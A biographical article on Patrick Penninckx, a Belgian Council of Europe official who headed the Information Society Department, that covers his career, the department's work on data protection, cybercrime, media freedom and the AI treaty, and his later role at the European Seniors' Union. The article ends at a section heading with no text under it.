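# Patrick Penninckx: career at the Council of Europe and leadership of its Information Society Department

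## Who is Patrick Penninckx, and what posts has Penninckx held?

Patrick Penninckx, born in 1959, is a Belgian former official of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He spent about 35 years there. From 2014 he headed its Information Society Department, which dealt with media freedom, internet governance, data protection, cybercrime and, later, artificial intelligence. He retired around 2024 and became Secretary General of the European Seniors' Union (ESU), an association of older people's organisations within the European People's Party (EPP), Europe's main centre-right party family.

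Penninckx no longer heads the department, although an official biography on the Council of Europe's website and a second page, the Council of Europe's *Patrick Penninckx*, still say "Currently heading". Someone revised the biography after February 2022, since it covers the department's work for Ukrainian journalists following the Russian invasion, but left the present tense in place. The best source for dates is the curriculum vitae that Penninckx signed on 27 August 2020, published as the Council of Europe's *Curriculum Vitae*. Most of the information about later years comes from the ESU.

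### The Council of Europe and its instruments

Ten European states founded the Council of Europe on 5 May 1949 to promote greater unity among themselves. After 1989 it admitted most Central and Eastern European countries and supported their political and legal reforms. Membership reached 47, then fell to 46 when the Council expelled Russia in 2022.

The European Union is a separate organisation. All 27 EU states also belong to the Council of Europe, but so do the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine, among others. EU institutions can pass laws that apply directly in the member states. The Council of Europe has no such power and depends on treaties that states choose to join, and on guidance. (The European Council, the regular meeting of EU leaders, is an EU institution in spite of its name.)

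Each member government of the Council of Europe has a seat on the Committee of Ministers, which makes the organisation's decisions and adopts its treaties and guidance. A Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, can ask the Committee to act but cannot require it to. The permanent staff, or Secretariat, work under a Secretary General. They prepare papers, organise the committees in which government experts negotiate, and run projects in member states. Penninckx was in the Secretariat throughout his career at the Council, so he never had a vote on the texts it adopted.

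Those texts are mostly conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that government experts negotiate and the Committee of Ministers adopts. Each state then decides whether to sign and ratify it. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and a state can spend years in the negotiations and still stay out. A recommendation is guidance from the Committee of Ministers to all member governments. It needs no ratification and takes effect sooner, but governments have no legal duty to follow it.

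### Youth work, political affairs and personnel, 1984–2009

Penninckx first trained as a social worker, at a college for Christian workers in Heverlee, Belgium, from 1978 to 1981. His thesis was on the role of youth and community workers in training the unemployed. He then studied social and political sciences at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven, completing a master's degree in 1984 with a major in public administration, international labour law and European institutions. His dissertation covered the Vredeling directive, a proposed European Community law on informing and consulting workers in multinational companies, and the European Trade Union Confederation's position on it. He added a postgraduate teaching diploma in 1986. His mother tongue is Dutch, his working languages were English and French, and he lists himself as fluent in German and Spanish.

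Penninckx's first post was in Brussels with the International Young Christian Workers, a Catholic youth movement, where he was regional and then European Secretary General from 1984 to 1989. In the European Seniors' Union's *2024 annual report* (2025), he described this work as defending the rights of young people, particularly those who were unemployed, in vocational training, from a migrant background or with fewer chances in education.

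In 1989 Penninckx moved to Strasbourg to join the Council of Europe's youth directorate. He worked there until 2000, first as a tutor, then as an administrator and finally as head of the education and training section, which trained youth workers. He co-ordinated manuals for them on project management, running an organisation and intercultural learning, and in 1992 a game called "The European Labyrinth", which explained how European youth bodies relate to one another. He also taught as a visiting professor on a master's course in European social studies run by the University of North London and a college in Maastricht.

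Penninckx also wrote three reports in these years for the United States Agency for International Development (USAID). The longest, at 120 pages, was a 1993 mid-term evaluation of humanitarian and development initiatives in Central and Eastern Europe. Two shorter reports followed in 1994, one on the development of non-governmental organisations in Russia and the newly independent states, and one on civil society in Central and Eastern Europe. Penninckx does not explain in his CV how he came to write for an American government agency while he was an official in Strasbourg. The subject was close to his work there, however, because the Council of Europe was then admitting and advising the same countries.

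After his time in the youth directorate, Penninckx was a political adviser in the Directorate General of Political Affairs in 2000 and 2001, working on relations with the United Nations and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). From 2002 to June 2003 he was seconded full-time to chair the Staff Committee, which represents employees in dealings with management. He then headed the Human Resources Policy and Development Division until August 2005.

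The available sources only outline his work in that division. A speaker biography from SEEDIG, a regional internet governance forum for south-eastern Europe, credits him with turning the administrative management of personnel into a "competency-based human resource policy", in which managers recruit and assess people against defined skills. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, and this one has no detail on what changed for the staff. Penninckx was next special adviser to the Secretary General and the Deputy Secretary General, the two most senior officials in the Secretariat, from 2005 to February 2009. His CV gives only the title of this post.

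### The Pompidou Group, 2009–2014

In March 2009 Penninckx became Executive Secretary of the Pompidou Group, the Council of Europe's body for co-operation between states on drug policy, where he ran the secretariat. His time in this post is the best documented part of his career before the Information Society Department. The Group began with a letter of 6 August 1971 in which the French President, Georges Pompidou, proposed to six other governments a permanent body of experts in law enforcement, addiction, public health and education. It became part of the Council of Europe in 1980 as a "partial agreement", which member states may join or leave as they wish. Officials from each government, called Permanent Correspondents, direct its work between ministerial conferences.

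Penninckx described his five years there in a short memoir in *Human Rights at the Heart of Drug Policies*, which also contains the fiftieth-anniversary history by Rigoni (2021). The memoir opens with his first meeting, in spring 2009, when the British correspondent told him privately that the United Kingdom was leaving. Denmark left the same year, and Germany, Spain and the Netherlands followed over the next two years, "despite serious efforts to keep the countries in".

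He says this happened because the Group had lost its distinct purpose. The EU had its own drug monitoring agency in Lisbon, which had grown partly out of the Group's earlier work and had since outgrown it. Several governments no longer saw what the Group added. Leaving was simple and took effect almost at once. The budget was also shrinking, and the Group had to give up staff to other parts of the organisation.

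The Group responded by concentrating on what the Lisbon agency did not do (training for practitioners, human rights in drug policy, co-operation projects) and by looking for members elsewhere. Serbia, North Macedonia, Moldova, Montenegro, and Bosnia and Herzegovina joined within a few years, as did Morocco in 2011 and Israel in 2013. Penninckx also credits contacts made in his time for the accession of Monaco in 2016 and Mexico in 2017, after he had left. The Council of Europe's *Towards a coherent policy on psychoactive substances* (2011), the proceedings of its November 2010 ministerial conference, lists 35 member states. By 2021 the Group had 41. Its numbers had recovered, but three large western European states had left, and most of the newcomers were smaller Balkan countries or states outside Europe.

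According to SEEDIG's biography, Penninckx led the Group "through major changes in membership profile" and introduced flexible working methods. The first claim holds up reasonably well. Courting prospective members is the kind of work an executive secretary does, and in his memoir he names the officials in Morocco, Israel and Mexico with whom he dealt. He is also fairly generous in crediting others. He thanks the Polish and French chairs of the Permanent Correspondents for constant support, and calls two officials from Croatia and Slovenia "instrumental" in setting up a network for south-eastern Europe. Morocco joined through MedNET, the Group's Mediterranean network, which France, the Netherlands, Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia had formed in 2006. Another official, Florence Mabileau, ran MedNET from within the secretariat.

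The claim about working methods is weaker, because member states ordered the changes, although Penninckx's secretariat presumably did much of the work to carry them out. Poland held the Group's presidency from 2007 to 2010, and at the 2010 conference the Group's chairman, Adam Fronczak, told ministers that the Polish presidency had started a review of the Group's strengths and weaknesses. The Permanent Correspondents then agreed on a more flexible agenda and changed the structure of the Group's steering bureau. Part of this process, including a mid-term conference in Warsaw in 2008, took place before Penninckx arrived. Fronczak also credited Poland with the idea of a training course for senior drug policy officials, and representatives of 29 states attended the pilot in spring 2010. Penninckx agrees that the course began as an initiative under the Polish presidency.

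The clearest example of who decides is a proposal for a convention on human rights in drug policies. The Permanent Correspondents drew it up at the request of the Parliamentary Assembly, but it went no further because the Committee of Ministers did not support it. Penninckx sees more success in Ukraine. The country did not join the Group during his time, but he suggests that its national drug strategy owed a good deal to the Group's human rights approach. He gives this judgement in an anniversary volume, where no Ukrainian official comments on it. The new funding he mentions is more concrete. A Luxembourg fund against crime became a sponsor, which led to a programme on criminal justice and prisons in several eastern European countries.

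In these years, Penninckx also advised the Secretary General's special representative for organisational development on planning and carrying out the reform of the whole Council of Europe. The Pompidou Group, which he was running at the time, was a target of that reform. Thorbjørn Jagland, then Secretary General, told the November 2010 conference that the Group was "at a crossroads" and, like the rest of the organisation, would "have to stand the efficiency test", according to the Council of Europe's *Ministerial Conference of the Pompidou Group to tackle drug policy challenges*. The CV does not attribute any particular reform measure to Penninckx's advice.

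### The Information Society Department and the OSCE candidacy

Penninckx left the Pompidou Group at the end of 2014 to head the Information Society Department, part of the Directorate General of Human Rights and Rule of Law. He stayed for about ten years, longer than in any post since the youth directorate. His remit also included partnerships with business.

ICANNWiki's *Patrick Penninckx*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of internet governance, gives 2009 as the year he joined the Council of Europe and 2013 as the year he became head of the department. The CV, which gives 1989 and 2014, is the better source because it lists every post in sequence, and the memoir of the Pompidou Group years confirms that he was still there in 2014. The ICANNWiki entry is based on a conference intake form and a LinkedIn profile, both from March 2016, and it lists personnel policy among his current duties,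 although he had given up that job in 2005. 2009 is probably the year he started his Pompidou Group post, mistaken for the start of his whole Council of Europe career.

For a few weeks in 2020, Penninckx appeared close to leaving the Council of Europe. The OSCE's Representative on Freedom of the Media monitors how its states treat journalists and speaks up when they break their commitments. The post fell vacant on 18 July 2020, when the French politician Harlem Désir's mandate ran out. The Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation's *At the OSCE, Azerbaijan sets a negative precedent for media freedom* (2020) blamed Azerbaijan and Tajikistan in particular for blocking the consensus needed to renew it. Three other OSCE leadership posts became vacant that month.

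In *Eleven candidates considered for top OSCE posts*, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2020) named the candidates in September, using internal documents. Penninckx, listed for Belgium, was one of five candidates for the media post. The others were Ditmir Bushati and Dimitrij Rupel, former foreign ministers of Albania and Slovenia; Maja Cappello of Italy, from the European Audiovisual Observatory; and Maria Teresa Ribeiro, Portugal's secretary of state for foreign affairs and co-operation.

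In November 2020, the Agence Europe journalist Véronique Leblanc wrote in her introduction to an interview, *For Patrick Penninckx, Head of Council of Europe Information Society Department*, that Penninckx was expected to succeed Désir in December. At a ministerial meeting in Tirana on 4 December, the OSCE instead appointed Ribeiro for three years (OSCE, 2020).

The reasons for Ribeiro's selection are not public. Liechtenstein explained that the selection takes place behind closed doors, that all 57 states have to agree, and that the four posts were likely to be filled as a single package, so a candidate could lose because of a bargain over another post. Geography and gender also counted. Nine of the eleven candidates came from EU countries, which bothered states further east, and Liechtenstein thought the women in the field included strong contenders for the media post. In a statement attached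 to the decision, Russia welcomed a better geographical balance across the OSCE's leadership. None of this shows how the states judged Penninckx, but it does make Leblanc's forecast look bold, since any one government could have blocked the appointment.

Penninckx stayed in the department, but his title changed towards the end. The biographical note in Hefele, Lavrelashvili and Hermans (2025), in *Generations Together*, a book for the ESU's thirtieth anniversary, lists him as head of both the Information Society Department and a Digital Development and Governance Department. Boussias Events' *Patrick Penninckx*, a speaker biography for a Greek public relations conference, places the second post after the first. Penninckx speaks of ten years at the head of the Information Society Department and does not mention a move. That would fit a late reorganisation or renaming better than a new appointment,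 though the date of the change is uncertain.

In 2024, ICCO, the international association of public relations consultancies, inducted Penninckx into its Hall of Fame under the newer title, "Head of Digital Development and Governance" (ICCO, 2024). The association created the honour in 2003 for people who have helped make the industry more international and raise its standards. Its announcement refers to a 35-year career and to partnerships with international and national institutions. The award is a sign of good relations with the communications industry, but it offers little evidence about the quality of the department's legal work.

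### Retirement and the European Seniors' Union

Penninckx retired after 35 years at the Council of Europe, probably in 2024, counting from 1989, though the exact day is unclear. In the ESU's 2024 annual report, he says he spent the whole period "in senior positions", which is slightly overstated because he started as a tutor.

The ESU, where Penninckx holds his new, unpaid post, is the EPP's official association for older people. It began on 7 November 1995 at an EPP congress in Madrid. Its president, Stefaan Vercamer, says it has 34 member organisations in 27 states, with more than 1.26 million members between them. Penninckx said he accepted the post because of his earlier contacts with the ESU and his "early career in organisations close to the EPP".

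An ESU congress in Leuven elected Vercamer, a former member of the Belgian parliament, in April 2024. The outgoing Secretary General, Guido Dumon, could not stand again. Under the ESU's rules, the president recommends a Secretary General, who serves for five years. The ESU's leadership chose Penninckx at a meeting in Enghien, Belgium, held on 16 and 17 May according to the annual report, or on 15 and 16 May according to the European Seniors' Union's *ESU Online Conference* (2024). According to the annual report, the leadership confirmed him in September and the wider executive committee took up the confirmation in November. May is the better start date for the job, since he was already chairing a discussion for the ESU at the beginning of July.

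Much of Penninckx's work for the ESU is representation. He was soon back in Strasbourg as a lobbyist for older people, attending meetings of the EPP's group in the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly in June and in the autumn of 2024. He also speaks for the ESU in the Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations. In the European Seniors' Union's *Interview with Patrick Penninckx* (2025), he named limited money as a major problem and said he wanted to recruit seniors' organisations both inside and outside the EU. He still works on digital issues, his old field. He contributed a chapter to *Generations Together* on older people's inclusion in the digital world, and told Vercamer in the interview that a European commissioner, Glenn Micallef, had invited him to join a coalition on digital inclusion.

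There is no sign that Penninckx changed posts again in 2026. As Secretary General of the European Seniors' Union (ESU), he signed the foreword to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in January. He also represents the ESU on the governing council of AGE Platform Europe, a network of older people's organisations that the ESU helped to found. A five-year term from 2024 would keep him in office until 2029.

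## What did the Information Society Department do on media, data protection and cybercrime?

The Information Society Department supported the committees that wrote the Council of Europe's treaties and guidance on media, personal data and cybercrime, and ran projects to help states apply them. It was part of a directorate for information society and action against crime, which Jan Kleijssen ran within the Directorate General of Human Rights and Rule of Law. The Council of Europe's *Follow-up to the Exchange of Letters* (2018), the programme of a meeting with internet companies, lists Silvia Grundmann as head of the Media and Internet Governance Division, Alexander Seger as head of the Cybercrime Division, Charlotte Altenhöner-Dion as head of the Internet Governance Unit and Peter Kimpian as programme manager for data protection. Urska Umek headed the Media Unit by 2022, according to EuroDIG's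 *Responding to disinformation in times of COVID-19 and geopolitical conflict* (2022).

Penninckx explained the working method to public relations consultants at an ICCO meeting in Rome on 6 June 2019. His slides, *Council of Europe action in the field of Information Society* (Penninckx, 2019), show it as a triangle of standards, monitoring and assistance. Standards are the conventions and recommendations, monitoring means surveys and committees that check how states apply them, and assistance means projects such as training judges or advising on a draft law. The Council of Europe uses the same method in most of its fields.

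Data protection and cybercrime each have a binding treaty, while media policy relies mainly on non-binding recommendations and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights enforces Article 10, and the department has no say in the Court's judgments.

### Data protection

Convention 108, which opened for signature in January 1981, was the first binding international treaty on personal data. States that join must write its principles into their own law. Organisations may collect personal data only fairly and lawfully, for a stated and legitimate purpose. They must keep the data accurate and secure, hold no more than the purpose requires, and not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. People have the right to find out whether an organisation holds data on them, to see it and to correct mistakes.

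The Convention prohibits the processing of sensitive data on race, politics, health, religion and sexual life unless a state's law provides appropriate safeguards. Without this exception, hospitals could not keep patient records on computers. Penninckx simplified the rule in his slides, where he wrote that the Convention "outlaws" such processing.

The Committee of Ministers adopted a protocol modernising the treaty on 18 May 2018, a week before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Under the new version, Convention 108+, people can object to a significant decision that a computer makes about them without anyone considering their views, and can ask for the reasoning behind it. Organisations must be able to show that they comply, and must report serious data breaches to the national data protection authority, which gains stronger powers. A committee of the treaty's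 parties will also assess whether each state's law and practice meet the standard, a review that the 1981 treaty did not include.

Most of this had not taken effect by late 2025 because the protocol was still a few ratifications short. It needed every party to Convention 108 to ratify it or, from October 2023, at least 38 of them. The 1981 text therefore remained the law between the parties. The 1981 treaty has spread well beyond Europe. Penninckx counted 54 countries in spring 2019, and Morocco's accession that year made 55.

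The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before the Council of Europe adopted Convention 108+, the modernised version of its 1981 convention. The two reforms ran in parallel for years, and the same European governments took part in both. A speaker at a business forum in October 2025 said that people sometimes call Convention 108+ the "mother of the GDPR" (Council of Europe, 2025), but the description fits the 1981 convention better.

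The department also worked on guidance about particular uses of data. Penninckx listed recommendations on employment and health records, guidelines on big data and a practical guide for the police.

### Cybercrime

The Budapest Convention opened for signature in November 2001. States that join must make it a crime to break into computer systems, intercept private transmissions, damage data, disrupt systems, or make and sell tools for these purposes. The Convention also covers computer-related fraud and forgery, child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement on a commercial scale.

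Its rules on evidence are broader and apply to any crime that leaves electronic traces, including murder and corruption. Police and prosecutors must have the power to order someone to preserve data before it disappears, make a person or company hand it over, and search computers.

Evidence held in another country is harder to obtain. If a Belgian prosecutor needs emails from a server in Japan, Belgium can quickly ask Japan to have the data preserved, because each party runs a contact point that answers day and night. Preservation only prevents deletion, so Belgium must then send a formal request for legal assistance to obtain the emails. Japanese authorities examine the request under their own law, which often takes months. Investigators may open data stored abroad without asking the other country only if the data is public or someone with the legal right to disclose it agrees.

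The Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, provides faster procedures for some of these cases. Authorities can order a service provider in another party's territory to identify an account holder without going through that country's government. They can also ask a domain name registrar to identify who registered a website. In a life-threatening emergency, states must handle requests quickly. Authorities must still mostly use the formal route to obtain the content of messages, and a state may opt out of direct orders to its companies. The protocol also has detailed data protection rules, since police forces will exchange more personal information under it.

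The committee of states party to the Convention negotiated the protocol, and Seger's division served as its secretariat. Companies could comment but had no vote. The Council of Europe (2022) recorded written comments from EuroISPA, an association of European internet service providers, and the security firm Kaspersky in December 2020. Apple, Google and ICANN, which co-ordinates the internet's domain names, joined a second round in May 2021.

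About 80 states had joined the Budapest Convention by late 2025, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Russia never signed the convention, even while it was a member of the Council of Europe. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force and still had fewer than that in 2025. Serbia and Japan were the first to ratify it, in 2023.

The division also trained investigators, often with EU funding and in countries well outside Europe. At a meeting in Tbilisi in February 2020, police and Facebook staff discussed how to request data from foreign companies. A workshop in spring 2021 dealt with the contact points, which are useful only if the staff on duty know how to handle a request.

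### Media freedom and journalism

The main text on journalists' safety is the Committee of Ministers' April 2016 recommendation that governments prevent attacks, protect journalists under threat, prosecute attackers and promote awareness of the problem. The Council of Europe also runs an online platform where journalists' organisations publish alerts about threats and attacks. Governments can reply to these alerts, but the Council cannot make them do so. In April 2019, Penninckx told an online news outlet that most Western Balkan countries had alerts that their governments had not answered (European Western Balkans' *[EWB Interview] Penninckx* (2019)).

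His Rome slides included survey results on journalists in south-eastern Europe, of whom 26% had experienced physical assault, 75% psychological violence and 59% cyberbullying. He also counted 17 cases since 2015 in which the murderers of journalists had gone unpunished. The 2016 recommendation had evidently not solved the problem three years later, though it would be unfair to expect that of guidance without legal force.

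The interview coincided with the end of JUFREX, a three-year programme that the Council of Europe ran jointly with the EU to train judges, prosecutors and lawyers in south-eastern Europe on freedom of expression. Penninckx reported 245 activities and more than 4,000 participants, over 2,000 of them legal professionals. He also offered better evidence than attendance figures. The region's academies for judges and prosecutors had adopted the training courses, so these could continue after the project money ran out, and national courts had cited Strasbourg case law in many judgments in 2017 and 2018. He did not compare these citations with the years before the programme, so it is hard to judge how much the programme contributed to them. He acknowledged that threats to the media persisted and that the EU had reported very little progress in the region.

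The department wanted public service media, broadcasters with a public mission and usually public funding, to be independent of the government of the day. Penninckx complained in the same interview of attempts to cut their budgets, abolish licence fees or interfere in how they are run. In Montenegro, a JUFREX inquiry into the media sector contributed to new laws on the media and the public broadcaster. In Serbia, the broadcasting regulator asked for a study of its own independence, and the government's draft media strategy referred to the result.

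The department's work on quality journalism dealt with funding. The Committee of Ministers issued a declaration on the finances of journalism in February 2019, and a longer recommendation was then being drafted. Penninckx said in 2019 that it would include tax relief for media companies, the option of non-profit status and direct support, which independent bodies should distribute so that governments could not buy favourable coverage. Ministers adopted the recommendation in March 2022.

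After Russia invaded Ukraine, the department turned to journalism in wartime. Penninckx "launched actions" in support of war reporters, Ukrainian journalists and public service media, according to his Council of Europe biography. The biography has no figures for money spent or journalists helped, so the scale of this support is unclear.

### How the 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries came about

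The department's work reached governments through texts such as the recommendation on the roles and responsibilities of internet intermediaries. Intermediaries are companies that carry, host or organise other people's content, such as access providers, search engines and social networks.

The work began when the Committee of Ministers set up a committee of experts on internet intermediaries for 2016 and 2017 to draft the text. Wolfgang Schulz, a law professor in Hamburg, chaired the 13-member committee, which included government nominees and independent specialists. The department's staff organised the meetings, prepared papers and helped with successive drafts. Penninckx supervised those staff and was responsible for their work. A secretariat can influence a text considerably at this stage through the background papers it chooses and the wording it suggests, but such influence is rarely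 documented publicly.

The draft next went to the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society, in which every member state has a seat. Government representatives could reopen any paragraph there and had to approve the text before it went further. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 7 March 2018. Agence Europe's *First guidelines of the Council of Europe on rights and responsibilities* listed freedom of expression as one of the two concerns behind the text, at a time when governments might be tempted to press companies to filter or block content.

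The result was a set of nearly 60 guidelines, which IP-Watch (2018) called "firmly worded". They cover subjects including privacy, transparency and access to a remedy. The most important rule for governments is that any demand they make on intermediaries should have a basis in law if it interferes with human rights, as LINX, the London internet exchange, pointed out to its members. For example, an official should not privately pressure a social network to remove a lawful post. Companies should explain their rules and give users a way to challenge a removal.

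EuroISPA (2018), an industry association, praised the guidelines' "balanced approach" to illegal content. This is unsurprising, since the guidelines protect service providers from informal government pressure and give them no new legal duties unless a state legislates.

Follow-up began on 23 May 2018, when companies came to Strasbourg to discuss the recommendation with the Committee of Ministers. Kleijssen opened and closed the morning workshop, which Schulz moderated. Moldova's ambassador, Corina Călugăru, opened the afternoon session with the ministers' representatives. Penninckx attended as one of about twenty Council of Europe officials and was not listed as a speaker on the programme.

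After that, it was up to each government. Two and a half years later, Penninckx said in an interview that self-regulation and co-regulation, in which companies apply rules under some public supervision, had "proven largely ineffective" against illegal content because they often lacked clarity and enforcement (Penninckx (2020), in *How to promote European Values in the Digital Field*). He named Russia, Ukraine, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Ireland as states that were passing their own laws instead. He wanted joint approaches so that the rules would not fragment, and called the EU's planned Digital Services Act very important. The EU adopted that law in 2022. It requires platforms to explain removals and hear complaints about them, so much of what the Council of Europe had recommended is now binding within the EU.

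### Agreements with technology companies

The partnership with companies also began with a decision by governments. In March 2016 the Committee of Ministers adopted an internet governance strategy that called for closer co-operation with business. On 8 November 2017 the Secretary General, Thorbjørn Jagland, exchanged letters with eight companies and six associations. The companies were Apple, Deutsche Telekom, Facebook, Google, Kaspersky, Microsoft, Orange and Telefónica (Council of Europe, 2017). Jagland said at the ceremony that the Council of Europe was giving the private sector a "formal, institutional role" for the first time (Council of Europe, *Ceremonial Signature*).

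The letters committed the companies to very little. Under the standard terms the Council of Europe published in 2022, the two sides agree to share information, exchange views and each name a liaison. Neither has to take part in, or support, anything the other does. The terms include no targets, audits or penalties. The Committee of Ministers decides case by case which company may join which committee.

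Companies gained rather more. The letters gave them a recognised status and let them, in the words of a Council of Europe background note, "sit side-by-side with governments" in shaping internet policy. In Rome, Penninckx openly listed a boost to public confidence and the chance to "influence the development of Council of Europe policies for the internet" among the opportunities for companies. Letting firms help write guidance on their own conduct carries an obvious risk. The safeguard is that only governments vote, but we cannot tell from this how much a company changes a draft beforehand.

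ICCO, which hosted Penninckx in Rome, joined the partnership in February 2020, eight months after his talk. When the association put him in its Hall of Fame in 2024, it belonged to a partnership he had been responsible for.

The Russian bank Sberbank joined the partnership in 2021, and the Secretary General ended its agreement on 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, remains one of the 27 partners listed on the partnership's current web page, the Council of Europe's *Assessing challenges*.

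*Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026) reports that the two signed a separate agreement in Strasbourg in early October 2026. It is meant to set up a framework for co-operation on human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026). Alain Berset, the Secretary General, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, marked the occasion together. Microsoft had been a partner since 2017, when letters went to a group of partners and covered subjects from child protection to culture. The new agreement is with Microsoft alone and focuses on AI.

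Penninckx had retired about two years before the Microsoft agreement and had no visible part in it. The agreement follows a direction he set out in 2019, when he told the Rome meeting that the partnership should move from single projects to longer-term and "more structural" co-operation. According to the Council of Europe, Matthias Kloth, head of a Digital Governance and Sport Department, now represents it at many AI meetings.

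### Penninckx's statements on media and disinformation

Penninckx's public statements were mostly about the media. In his best-known line, he told Leblanc in November 2020 that "the media world has become a jungle". He spoke more carefully in his longer interviews.

In the April 2019 interview, Penninckx called journalism a public good that needs "structural and financial support". He did not fear that its core would disappear, and noted that there had always been a market for sensationalism. He preferred teaching people of all ages to recognise reliable sources, and warned that excessive measures against false information could do more damage than the information itself. He also said that the large platforms were making the most money from journalists' work and should share it more fairly.

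By the M100 media colloquium in Potsdam on 17 September 2020, his emphasis had moved towards law. He said states had a duty to protect people from abuses by private companies, as well as to refrain from violations themselves. He wanted police to treat online threats against journalists as real offences and to be trained to investigate them. He also expressed his doubts about self-regulation in the same interview. The two positions are compatible, since a state can regulate how platforms operate without deciding which statements are true, but he had clearly become less patient with the companies his department counted as partners.

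He spoke on similar subjects at other events. His Council of Europe biography links to videos from a conference in Ljubljana ("Why quality journalism matters?"), a media freedom conference in Gdansk and ICCO's global summit in 2020. In April 2021 he spoke about distrust of the media at a seminar that Portugal organised during its EU presidency. Three days later, at a debate organised by the University of Leuven and the province of Flemish Brabant, he discussed cybercrime and data protection, on which he spoke less often. He told the assembly of the News Media Coalition, a group that defends press access to events, that media freedom in sport deserved policy makers' attention (News Media Coalition's *Senior official at the Council of Europe recalls the importance of media*).

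On 7 April 2022, six weeks into the war in Ukraine, Penninckx spoke to visitors in Strasbourg about disinformation, "from fake news to propaganda wars". According to the Council of Europe's *Disinformation in the digital age* (2022), the remedies he described were still studies, recommendations, work with business and better public understanding of information.

He returned to the subject after moving to the European Seniors' Union, in a talk for Greek communications professionals called "Truth Under Pressure". The organisers' summary on the Boussias Events page mentions a "forthcoming Convention" against foreign influence through fake news. A treaty would go well beyond the guidance Penninckx's department had produced on disinformation. His 2019 warning about excessive responses would also be relevant again, because governments would have to agree on what counts as false and who decides.

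## What part did Penninckx and the department play in the Council of Europe's work on AI?

Penninckx's department did much of the Council of Europe's early work on algorithms, but two committees of government representatives prepared the AI treaty. The committees had chairs from Slovenia and Switzerland and their own secretariat. Jan Kleijssen, the director above Penninckx, co-ordinated the permanent staff's work on AI and often spoke for them about it. Penninckx attended the committees as a head of department. By early 2024 the unit that staffed the negotiations very probably reported to him, though it is uncertain when that began.

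### How AI entered the department's work

In slides he presented in Rome in June 2019, Penninckx listed AI as one of the department's five fields. The slides are better evidence of roughly when AI became part of its work than his biographies, because event organisers often reuse old texts. An older biography from EuroDIG, a yearly European forum on internet governance, lists media, internet governance, data protection and cybercrime. SEEDIG's 2020 biography and the official Council of Europe biography add artificial intelligence, but EuroDIG was still using a version without it in June 2023, in the middle of the treaty negotiations.

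The Council's work on AI grew out of media policy. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who later chaired the treaty talks, recalled in Digital Watch's *Innovation and ethical implication* that AI probably came up first in the Council's committee on media and the information society, which Penninckx's department supported. Social networks were already using algorithms to remove posts and choose what people saw, so anyone working on freedom of expression online had to deal with those algorithms.

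The reading list in EuroDIG's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019) includes a December 2017 expert study on algorithms and human rights. The study covered ways governments could limit the harm from automated data processing. On 13 February 2019 the Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on the "manipulative capabilities" of algorithms. The declaration gave governments no new legal duties. Penninckx told his Rome audience that it raised awareness of algorithms' effects on people's opinions, public communication and democratic processes.

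Two weeks later, on 26 and 27 February, the Council of Europe held a conference on AI in Helsinki with Finland, which then held the presidency of the Committee of Ministers. The department prepared the Council of Europe's brochure for it, *Governing the Game Changer* (2019). Many speakers doubted that ethical codes could replace binding law. The twelve conclusions called for risk assessments, effective supervision and automated processes that a human reviewer can examine. They also called for more guidance in particular sectors, a search for gaps in existing law and an assessment of whether further measures were necessary, but not for a treaty.

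The Council of Europe's conference page lists "Conference Conclusions by Aeva Aittoniemi and Patrick Penninckx". These conclusions are his most visible contribution to the AI work, but it is unclear how much of the text he drafted. The printed programme lists three academics to report on the panels and Kleijssen to give the Secretariat's closing remarks.

The foreign ministers of the member states considered a treaty on AI in May 2019, and Penninckx and Kleijssen described their decision differently. In his slides of 6 June, Penninckx quoted the ministers as wanting to "examine the feasibility of a legal framework". On 19 June, Kleijssen told EuroDIG that they had given an "instruction to start working on a binding, legal instrument". Penninckx's version was closer to what the ministers had decided, although work on a binding instrument did follow.

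Meanwhile, the older line of work produced one more text, a 2020 recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. It appears as a draft in Penninckx's 2019 slides and as a finished standard in his slides for the talk *Information Society developments and challenges* (Penninckx, 2021).

### The committees behind the treaty

The Committee of Ministers adopted the mandate of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) on 11 September 2019. CADE's *Council of Europe establishes Ad Hoc Committee on AI* describes CAHAI's task as studying, after wide consultation, whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain.

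CAHAI first met in Strasbourg from 18 to 20 November 2019. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) lists Kleijssen and Penninckx among the senior officials. It lists the committee's secretariat separately, with Clementina Barbaro and Livia Stoica Becht as co-secretaries and Yannick Meneceur as policy adviser. Schneider represented both Switzerland and the media committee. Microsoft and two telecommunications associations attended as observers through the Council's partnership with technology companies.

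Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired the committee's meeting of 15 to 17 December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2021). The committee completed its feasibility study that month. In his 2021 slides, Penninckx described the aim as a combination of complementary binding and non-binding texts.

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty and held its first meeting in Rome from 4 to 6 April. All 46 member states took part. According to the Council of Europe, so did the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and six other countries, including Australia and Uruguay. There were also 68 representatives from civil society, universities and industry. Schneider chaired the committee. In October 2023 he also moderated the Council of Europe's session on AI at the United Nations' Internet Governance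 Forum (IGF), where Bjørn Berge, the Deputy Secretary General, gave the opening speech (IGF's *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023)).

European leaders had made the treaty a priority at a summit in Reykjavík in May 2023. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September. The EU and nine states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, signed that day.

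### Did the committees' staff report to Penninckx?

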